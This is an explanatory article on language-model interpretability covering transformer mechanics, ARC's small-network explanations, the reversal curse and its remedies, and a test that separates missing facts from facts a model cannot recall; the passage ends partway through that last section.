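# What a large language model's behaviour can reveal, and why its inner workings remain opaque

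## What is known about a language model, and what is not

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a program to produce their replies one piece at a time. The program contains a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a huge set of stored numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, but it doesn't record why each one has the value it has. The makers of a model can copy it, run it and read every number in it, and still be unable to fully explain how it arrives at an answer or predict what it will do with text that nobody has tried on it. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how models produce their answers and to make their behaviour easier to predict.

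### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models share a design, the transformer, that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to follow in detail. According to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), it has 48 layers, each with 25 attention heads and 6,400 neurons. It uses vectors of 1,600 numbers and stores about 1.5 billion numbers in all. Suppose someone gives it the prompt "The capital of France is".

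The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has five. The program splits rarer words into several tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries (*Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, 2020).

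A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, here a list of 1,600 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The five vectors pass through the 48 layers in turn. Every layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the vectors $h$ into

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

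Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes a "query" from the vector there and compares it with a "key" from that position and from every earlier one. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then sums a third set of vectors, the "values", in proportion to those weights and adds the result to the vector at the original position. The vector at "is" can therefore take in information from "France" even if that word is three hundred words back. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

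The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives its formula:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. It takes a weighted sum of the 1,600 incoming numbers, adds a constant and passes the total through the function $\sigma$, which gives almost zero for clearly negative totals and leaves clearly positive ones nearly unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds it to the layer's output. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so the two matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ hold about 20.5 million numbers in each layer and 983 million in all 48, roughly two thirds of the model. Much of a model's recall of facts appears to happen in these layers.

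After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "the" and 2 for "located", the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

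The computation uses two kinds of numbers. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt. The model computes activations as it processes a particular text. For the five tokens of this prompt, the neurons alone produce over 1.5 million activations.

### Training, and why nobody writes the rules

Developers start with random parameters because they have no idea how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. They then give the model a very large body of text and a single task, to predict the next token. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right token. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty would be 0.17 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 84 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. An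 algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. This repeats over trillions of predictions.

Nobody writes a line of code that connects France with Paris. Whatever connects them in the finished model is a side effect of a great many small adjustments, each of which also had to work for other sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Developers of chat assistants add further stages that train the model to follow instructions, imitate answers that human raters preferred, or write out intermediate reasoning. Those stages adjust the same parameters by similar automatic means, again without supplying a list of rules.

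Even someone who knows exactly what the training data rewarded may not know what the network learned. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper set a puzzle using a small transformer he had trained to sort inputs by a hidden rule. Solvers had to find both the rule and the network's mechanism. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* identifies the mechanism but argues that the rule could not be recovered, because the network had never learned it and had instead learned something else that produced the labels.

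### Three kinds of ignorance

The architecture of an open model, one whose developer has published the weights, is public, and its training objective is simple to state. Anyone with a suitable computer can read every parameter and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. What remains unknown falls into three groups, which are useful to separate because they have different remedies.

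The companies behind many leading models keep the weights private, so outsiders see only the text that goes in and comes out. Outsiders do not know how large these models are, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate their parameter counts from the number of facts they can reproduce. In principle, a company could easily solve the access problem if it shared the weights or let an auditor work with them on its premises.

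**We have no accurate description short enough to understand.** GPT-2 XL's code and 1.5 billion parameters describe it completely and correctly, but reading the parameters aloud at one per second would take 47 years and would not help a listener understand the model's behaviour. People want a shorter description that still gets the behaviour right. One approach is to explain each neuron separately. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, in 48 layers of 6,400, and in May 2023 OpenAI had a later model, GPT-4, write a short explanation of each one and then score how well the explanation matched the neuron's activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that a little over 1,000 explanations, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or better, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Researchers still dispute how readable neurons are, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural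 Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the most confident of these explanations. GPT-2 XL is also tiny by the standards of 2026, when a model with a trillion parameters is more than 600 times as large.

**No reliable prediction of behaviour.** Anyone who has a model's weights can find out what it does with a particular prompt by running it. But the questions that matter in practice are usually about prompts that nobody has run, such as whether a model ever gives a certain kind of dangerous advice, or how it will act in a situation its testers did not think of. GPT-2's list of tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts of just five tokens, and running them all at a billion a second would take about ten million years. Testing a random sample gives a good estimate of average behaviour but a poor one of rare behaviour. If a model fails on one prompt in a million,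 a test with 10,000 random prompts has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures.

Access helps with the last two problems but does not solve them. The weights of GPT-2 XL have been available for years, yet when OpenAI examined its neurons, the great majority still had no good explanation. According to Quanta Magazine, a model's parameters and activations do not provide an explanation and are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt. Keller and Eisenmann make the point by considering the levels at which one might understand a machine. Engineers understand the hardware, the algorithm is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and people chose the training objective, yet models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from any of these.

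### Whether size is to blame

With billions of parameters in play, sheer size looks like explanation enough. The best evidence against that view comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from early 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each of which performs a simple task. ARC has spent longest on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and keep a short list of neuron activations $h$, which they update at every step:

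$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest case shows what a full explanation looks like. ARC's analysis of a trained network with two neurons produced a cleaned-up version in which all ten parameters are +1 or −1. Given the sequence 3, 5, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. This is because one neuron computes how much the second number exceeds the first, the other computes the reverse, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first position. A few lines of algebra prove that this works for any two different numbers, so nobody has to run the network again to know what it will do. The trained original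 follows the same scheme with slightly uneven parameters. From those parameters, ARC calculated that it should err about once in 13,000 sequences, which is very close to the measured error rate.

| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | almost 100% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

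ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network compute. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. Three more hold similar quantities, such as the maximum with one particular recent number left out. Leaving a number out is useful because the second-largest number is the maximum of what remains once the largest is removed. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. The trained network as a whole is harder to explain because most of the other eleven neurons have denser connections, ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network, and the small errors in its approximations add up.

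ARC's standard is strict. It counts a network as explained only if the explanation yields an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying out examples. ARC judges the estimate by one of two tests. To pass the easier one, the estimate must be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. The harder test, which defines full understanding, adds up in bits all the coincidences that the explanation had to check or leaves unexplained, and the total must be no more than the training process put in. For the ten-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits. Many researchers would accept a weaker standard and say that ARC already understands a fair part of the larger network. One group's failure also doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible. But size can hardly explain the failure, since the larger network's 432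 numbers fit on a single page, ARC had all of them, and the task takes one sentence to state.

ARC attributes the difficulty more to depth. The ten-parameter network was simple enough to check piece by piece, where each piece is a region of inputs over which the output follows one straight-line formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach soon becomes infeasible unless there is some hidden regularity to exploit.

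ARC's later paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns networks with random parameters, before any training. It gives a way to estimate such a network's average output from the weights without running the network, and when the layers are wide, this is more efficient than sampling. These networks have learned nothing, so there is no learned structure to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step towards doing the same for trained networks. The result isn't progress on explaining what a chat assistant does, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in what training builds.

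### Two kinds of evidence

Investigators can learn more about a language model from two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's inputs and outputs, including anything it writes about itself. Internal evidence comes from its parameters and activations. How much of either is enough depends on the claim being tested.

One correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows Paris is the capital of France, because that sentence may appear thousands of times in its training data. A good behavioural case needs correct answers to wordings that are unlikely to be in the training data. It also needs correct answers about other countries, to rule out a model that answers "Paris" for every country in Europe. The model should be able to name the country when given the capital as well as the capital when given the country, since a model that learned a fact in one order can fail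 to produce it in the other. Failures are harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced the right answer. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

Internal evidence for the same claim would have to show that the model's activations contain the fact and that the model uses it. Finding the fact in the activations establishes only the first, so researchers test the second by intervening. They might record certain activations while the model processes a prompt about Italy, paste them into its processing of the prompt about France, and see whether the answer changes to "Rome" while unrelated answers stay the same. Researchers have located facts by this method, though Quanta Magazine notes that even when there is strong evidence that a model stores something in one part, editing another part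 can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it. A successful intervention therefore shows that a part matters to the answer, but not that the fact is stored only there.

The claim that a model computes X by doing Y requires more evidence. Behaviour can refute it if Y would lead to certain mistakes and the model does not make them. But behaviour alone cannot confirm it, because different computations can give the same outputs. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes how networks that learn the same algorithmic task settle on different algorithms, and how a small change in architecture can change which one they learn. To support the claim with internal evidence, researchers have to identify the steps of Y inside the model, show that changing an intermediate result changes the output as Y predicts, and show that these steps account for most of the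 model's performance, on fresh inputs as well as the ones that suggested Y. If the answer stays the same when a component is switched off, that does not prove the component was unused, because researchers have seen other components take over the work of one they switched off.

By this measure, the 95.3 per cent accuracy of ARC's 432-parameter network is good behavioural evidence that it can usually find the second-largest number. One reasonable hypothesis is that it does so by comparing maxima with one number left out. Evidence from five neurons supports this, and the hand-built network proves that the method would work, but it is not yet known whether the trained network uses it.

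## Testing a fact in both directions

A language model can learn from its training text that A is B and still fail to produce A when someone asks about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. For example, a model whose training text contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", but never states the fact in reverse, may correctly say who Tereshkova was yet be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?".

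Their definition is stricter than a wrong answer. Suppose the training text gives a name $n$ followed by a description $d$, and let $r$ be some other name picked at random. The model has the reversal curse if, when the prompt contains only the description, the right name is on average no more likely than the random one:

$$P(n \mid d) \le P(r \mid d).$$

By this definition the training has left no detectable trace of the fact in the reverse direction.

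### How to run the test

A clean test needs an invented fact whose reverse question has only one correct answer. France and Paris would make a poor test, because web text contains that pair in both orders. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" works because the description picks out one person. If the fact were only that she is a director, thousands of names would correctly answer the reverse question.

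The tester then fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new texts, using sentences that state the fact in one order only. The tester next asks questions in wordings that the training sentences did not use, some in the trained order and some in reverse. The questions in the trained order are a control. If the model fails those too, it never learned the fact, so its failure in reverse doesn't show that it can't reverse a fact it has learned.

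The last step is to compare the probability of the correct name with that of another name from the same training set. This can pick up partial learning that a count of right answers would miss, such as a rise in the correct name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The comparison name has to come from the same set because fine-tuning may make all the invented names more likely, whatever the question.

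Berglund and colleagues did this with GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders in separate documents. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The third group was there to help the model, which might learn from it that facts of this kind can be turned round. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

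| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0 per cent score is lower than the 96.7 per cent score partly because a model has to reproduce a whole description word for word to be marked correct, which is harder than reproducing a name. Guessing at random among the thirty names would have scored 3.3 per cent.

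Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the correct name and to a random one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 three times at each of four sizes, and their statistical tests found no difference in any of the twelve runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random name, or roughly one chance in 35,000 against one in 29,000. The random name was slightly more probable in eleven of the twelve runs, so the data give no sign of a small preference for the correct name that a larger sample would reveal.

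It is hard to prove that something never happens, since some other training setup might have worked, but the paper reports many attempts. Changing the learning rate and batch size did not help, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama-1 models. Even with the number of documents raised to 40,000, a small GPT-3 scored 99.9 per cent on the description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse. In another experiment the facts were instructions about how to answer a question. The Llama models scored above 80 per cent when the instruction gave the question before the answer, and below 7 per cent, about chance level, when it gave the answer first. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding a few days later for models they had trained from scratch, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

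The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact there, after three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed it with 100 per cent accuracy, except the smallest, which scored 96.67 per cent on one of the two kinds of fact. The difficulty is therefore in recalling a fact from the weights in the opposite direction to the one in which it was learned. To test this, a tester must keep the fact, and any sentence that implies it, out of the prompt.

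### Celebrities and their parents

Tests with invented celebrities show that the effect exists, but not that it matters for facts a model picked up in ordinary training. To find out, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When they gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

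This result is widely quoted, but it is much weaker evidence than the first experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. Berglund and colleagues suppose that the data had many sentences naming Cruise before his mother and few in the reverse order, which is plausible, but they could not check.

The pairs are also a biased sample, because each was included only if GPT-4 had already answered the question about the parent correctly. Its score in that direction is therefore 100 per cent on these pairs, and nobody tested the dropped pairs in reverse. The 79 per cent score implies a full set of about 2,000 questions, of which GPT-4 failed about 420. Even if it had got all of those right in reverse, its reverse score over the full set would be about 47 per cent, still far below 79, so the selection cannot explain the whole gap.

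The researchers scored the reverse questions generously. Because a parent may have several children, they asked each question ten times and counted a success if any one of the answers was the celebrity. A chart caption in the same paper gives GPT-4's score as 28 per cent instead of 33, and the researchers warn that slightly different prompts could have raised it. The prompt also offered "I don't know" as an answer, so a refusal would look the same as a missing fact. Refusals are possible because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and a film star's mother is closer to being one than the star is.

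To check whether refusals explained the result, Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which have had only next-token training and none of the later stages that teach an assistant what to decline. All the Llama-1 models were much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals are unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't use its score on this list to predict how a frontier model of 2026 would do.

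Song lyrics are a cleaner natural example, since people nearly always write them down in one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 about two neighbouring lines of the American national anthem. Both models could supply the second line when given the first, but neither could supply the first when given the second.

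### Why next-token training has this effect

For the sentence "A is B", treating A and B as single tokens, the training penalties add up to

$$-\log P(\text{A}) \;-\; \log P(\text{is} \mid \text{A}) \;-\; \log P(\text{B} \mid \text{A is}).$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting B after seeing A, but no term rewards it for predicting A after seeing B, because the model predicts A before it reaches B.

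The reverse question starts a new text with B at the beginning, and the model has a separate set of predictions for what follows. Training on "A is B" did not directly change those predictions. The probabilities of whole "A is B" sentences do determine how likely A is, given that the sentence ended in B, but answering the reverse question does not require the model to work backwards through that sentence.

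A toy model makes this exact. For each pair of tokens, it stores one score $Y_{C,A}$ that measures how strongly token C should follow token A. The softmax function turns the scores for what follows A into the probabilities $P(C \mid A)$.

Training on A followed by B lowers the penalty $L = -\log P(B \mid A)$. The slope of the penalty with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = P(B \mid A) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,A}} = P(C \mid A) \ \text{ for } C \neq B, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}} = 0 \ \text{ for all } C.$$

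The first slope is negative, so training raises the score for B after A. The second is positive, so training lowers the scores of the other tokens after A. The third is zero, so the scores for what follows B never change. If all scores start at zero, $P(B \mid A)$ climbs towards 1 while $P(A \mid B)$ stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 0.002 per cent. Jeon, Shin and colleagues prove a result of this form for a one-layer model in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026).

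Real models have many layers, and each parameter affects many predictions, so an update that makes B more likely after A could in principle also make A more likely after B. The derivation shows only that training does not reward this side effect. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about B to the model's representation of A, perhaps in the MLP layers, without adding information about A to its representation of B. They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how strongly individual training texts affect the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts with the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts with them in the opposite order, both for facts and for translation between English and Mandarin.

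### Word order, or the meaning of "father"?

A model may instead fail because it never learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Without that link, it can't infer "B is the son of A" from "A is the father of B".

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, set up an experiment that separates the two. They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 from scratch on sentences about made-up families. For most of the families the text stated each relation both ways. For 500 test families it gave one direction only, for example "A is the father of B". That allows three questions:

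| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Needs the inverse relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | as in training | no |
| Who is the son of A? | B | as in training | yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | reversed | no |

If the models don't understand inverse relations, they should fail the second question. If the problem is word order, they should fail the third, even though it uses the same word as the training text. With suitable training settings, they correctly answered more than 95 per cent of questions like the second, but did far worse whenever the order of the names was reversed. They did about as badly in reverse on symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no inverse word to learn.

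This is good evidence that word order alone can produce the failure, but a small model can also lack the inverse relation. Putting the fact in the prompt tests for this. Zhu and colleagues did so, using names that were new to the model, and asked it to complete the inverse statement. Models trained on few families scored near zero, and scores rose sharply only with several thousand. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 scored 6 per cent with no extra training, below 40 per cent after 30,000 training samples and about 99 per cent after 50,000. GPT-3 passed this check in the celebrity experiment, so a lack of understanding cannot explain its failure there.

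Zhu and colleagues find no gap between the two directions for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders in the training text. That fits the word-order explanation, but jobs and family relations also differ in other ways, and a cleaner comparison would have used the same facts. The study is also limited because all the text came from templates, most results come from a single training run, and they did not test whether the order effect appears in the pretrained GPT-2.

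### Remedies

If the model fails because it never has to predict A from B, the obvious remedy is to train it to do so. Golovneva and colleagues train on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, and in effect learns reversed English as a second language. Keeping the words of each name in order matters. In a test with made-up five-word names, reversing the order of all the words gave 2.0 per cent accuracy on reverse questions, while reversing everything except the names gave 100 per cent. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing the order of the chunks also works, if the chunks can be long enough to hold a whole name or description.

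A second approach hides words during training. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two versions of it. In masked language modelling, the method behind Google's older model BERT, the network has to fill in blanked-out tokens and can use the words on both sides of each gap. For ordinary left-to-right models, the trainer instead places a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence. The model reads the copy first, so it has already seen B when it has to predict A at the start of the complete sentence.

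Masked diffusion models write a whole text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models (LLaDA and Dream) and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the model and training objective unchanged but add training sentences that seem to contain no information. Alongside "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", the training set includes "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The test question is "The wife of Bob is?", which no training sentence answers directly.

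| Remedy | Model and test | Reverse accuracy with ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B, invented celebrities, name wanted | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Reversed text (Golovneva and colleagues) | the same, description wanted | 4.0% | 70.0% |
| Masked language modelling (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | BERT-Large, invented celebrities | near 0% (Gemma-3 4B) | 86.4% |
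| Masked copy before the text (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Gemma-3 4B, invented celebrities | near 0% | 45.0% |
| Diffusion model (Jeon and colleagues) | LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, parents and children | 0.5–15.9% (three left-to-right models) | 43.7–54.0% |
| Identity bridge (Ma and colleagues) | Llama-3.2 1B, 100 made-up pairs | about 0% | about 50% |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because the models, facts and scoring differ. Golovneva and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as correct if the right words appear anywhere in the first 64 tokens. Their 99.0 and 70.0 per cent come from the random-chunk version; the version that kept only names intact scored 89.7 per cent when the answer was a name and 6.0 per cent when it was a description. Qwen-3.5 4B, one of the left-to-right models that Jeon and colleagues tested, is a recent model built for reasoning. It answered 99 to 100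 per cent of the parent and child questions correctly in the trained direction and 1 to 3 per cent in reverse, so the effect persists despite newer training methods, at least for facts that a model learns by fine-tuning.

Training on reversed text gives the best results on invented facts, but much weaker results on real knowledge. Golovneva and colleagues used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch. Given a parent and ten tries, the model named the celebrity child 10.4 per cent of the time, against 3.9 per cent for an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. On nine standard benchmarks, a version that used random chunks averaged 48.8 per cent and the ordinary model 49.4, although the reversed-text model had seen only half as much distinct text. In a separate test with invented biographies, a model trained on reversed text recovered 99 per cent of full names when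 the question listed all six facts about a person, but none when it gave only the date of birth. Golovneva and colleagues think the model had linked the name to all the facts jointly, and so could not find it from one of them.

The identity bridge is the most surprising remedy and the most fragile. Ma and colleagues prove that in a one-layer model the added sentences push training towards weights that also hold the reverse fact. But when they replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice", the real model never learned to reverse any facts. Reverse accuracy also fell as names got longer, from close to 100 per cent when the "names" were one-token numbers such as 34, to about 50 per cent for two-token names such as Sophia and 10 per cent for three-token names such as Catalina. A common mistake was to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob, which is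 what we would expect if the model had learned from the added sentences to repeat the name in the question. Using the wrong value for the setting that penalises large weights also cut accuracy, from 55 to 12 per cent.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, in a form that serves either question, or as two separate entries, one for getting from A to B and one for getting from B to A. Either way it would pass the behavioural test, so Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside the models that masking had enabled to answer in both directions.

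They first established which part of the training lets a model complete a fact in reverse. Their simplest benchmark has 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data include all the facts in both directions except for 200, which appear only as "A > B" and which the model has to complete from "B <". Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on these 200, while masked language modelling scored 100 per cent and the masked copy 99.5. On a second benchmark, with sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the two masking methods scored 60.2 and 16.7 per cent respectively.

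They then repeated the training with a single change. The trainer could hide the relation or B, but never A, which the paper calls the source. Reverse accuracy fell to 0 per cent on the three benchmarks where this change made sense, including the invented celebrities. Masking therefore helps only when it forces the model to produce A from the rest of the sentence, as the derivation from next-token training suggests. Even this was not enough for masked language modelling on the simplest benchmark, where only a version that sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B worked reliably.

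A further experiment never hid B, so the model read B in every training sentence and used it to predict the other words. After training, it scored 0 per cent at completing "A >" with B, even though it had seen the sentence in exactly that order. In this setup, the model learned to produce only the words that training had required it to produce.

Next they recorded the activations of neurons in the MLP layers at the position where the model is about to answer, once for the forward question and once for the reverse one, and measured the cosine distance between the two sets. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the model kept one shared record of the fact, the two sets should be closer together than the activations for unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, they were far apart. In the model trained by masked language modelling, the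 activations for a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

Distance alone does not show whether the model connects a fact to its reverse, because the model might have one general operation that turns the record of any fact into the record of its reverse. Word vectors have a similar regularity, in that the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for such an operation with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads information from a weighted sum of activations. From the activations for the forward question, they subtracted either those for the reverse question or those for some other fact. The probe had to classify each difference as one kind or the other. A consistent reversing operation would leave a recognisable pattern in the first kind.

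With the masked-copy method, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact, scoring about 50 per cent, which is chance. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that with both methods, the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

The evidence for this is suggestive but rather thin. The distances come from only twenty facts. A linear probe can find only patterns that a weighted sum can pick out, so its failure doesn't rule out a more complicated reversing operation, as the paper notes. A probe can also score near chance because it had too few examples to learn from, and even the simplest benchmark holds out only 200 facts. The two masking methods ran on very different pretrained models, BERT-Large with 340 million parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 billion, so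 differences between them may come from the models. The two analyses also disagree on a detail, namely which model groups facts about the same source more tightly. It is the masked-copy model according to the distances and the other model according to the probe.

When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the models "glon are more dangerous than" and a blank, which puts the names in the wrong order for that relation, the models never filled the blank with "femp". This rules out the simple explanation that they had only learned that "femp" and "glon" go together.

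Jeon and colleagues' account of diffusion models seems to contradict the idea of two entries, because it rests on shared storage. Random masking of "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B", whereas the reverse question is "B is [blank]". They argue that training on the first helps with the second because the model stores how strongly B indicates A in a form that does not depend on the positions of the two words. Position affects only how much the blank attends to B. In one-layer models with sequences of ten tokens, changing only the position encoding raised reverse accuracy from 11.5 per cent to 43.1 or 99.8 per cent, consistent with the theory. They prove the theory only for one layer, though patterns in LLaDA and Dream are also consistent with it.

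These models, however, use the same entry for two positions of the blank, and in both the model has to get from B to A. Getting from A to B uses a different entry, just as $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are different numbers in the toy model. The two papers are therefore compatible, and neither reports a model that stores a fact once and reads it in both directions.

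## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot recall

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Suppose someone asks a model which famous band first played there, and its answer is marked wrong. The model may never have learned the fact. Or it may have learned it only with the band's name first, and could still name the club if asked where Oasis first played. The program running the model also picks each token partly at random, so the model might answer correctly on the next try. The model may not be at fault at all if the question fits several bands or the grader rejected a correct answer.

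When a model fails to give a fact, the remedy depends on the cause. If the model never learned the fact, a bigger model or more training text can help. If it has stored the fact but can't recall it, more of the same text may do little, and it makes more sense to change how the model uses what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test meant to separate these two cases. The test uses only a model's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

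### Six prompts for one fact

The test uses the opening of a Wikipedia page, which the model probably read in training. Each fact links two names in that text, a subject and an object that comes later. To find out whether the model has stored the fact, the tester shows it the text up to the object and asks it to continue. A second prompt gives the same context but ends in a question, because chat assistants often answer questions better than they continue documents. The model has to respond to both prompts without thinking, meaning without writing anything before its final answer, because otherwise it might work the answer out from other facts.

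Four more questions omit the context. Two direct questions ask for the object, and two reverse ones ask for the subject. In each pair, one question stays close to the source's wording and the other is worded as a person might type it.

The tester collects eight responses to each prompt, and another language model marks them as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. The last two marks cover answers at the wrong level of detail and refusals, and they don't count. If $c$ responses are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade is

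$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two prompts with context has a grade above 0.5. It counts as known only if all four questions without context have grades above 0.5.

Take an invented fact from an invented page: "The Marlow Street Players are an amateur theatre company from Leeds. They gave their first performance at Corbett Hall." The reverse question has to mention Leeds, since other companies may have started at the same hall. A model might produce these results:

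| Prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to continue | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | – |
| Text, then a question | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | – |
| Direct question | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Direct question, casual wording | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reverse question | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reverse question, casual wording | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

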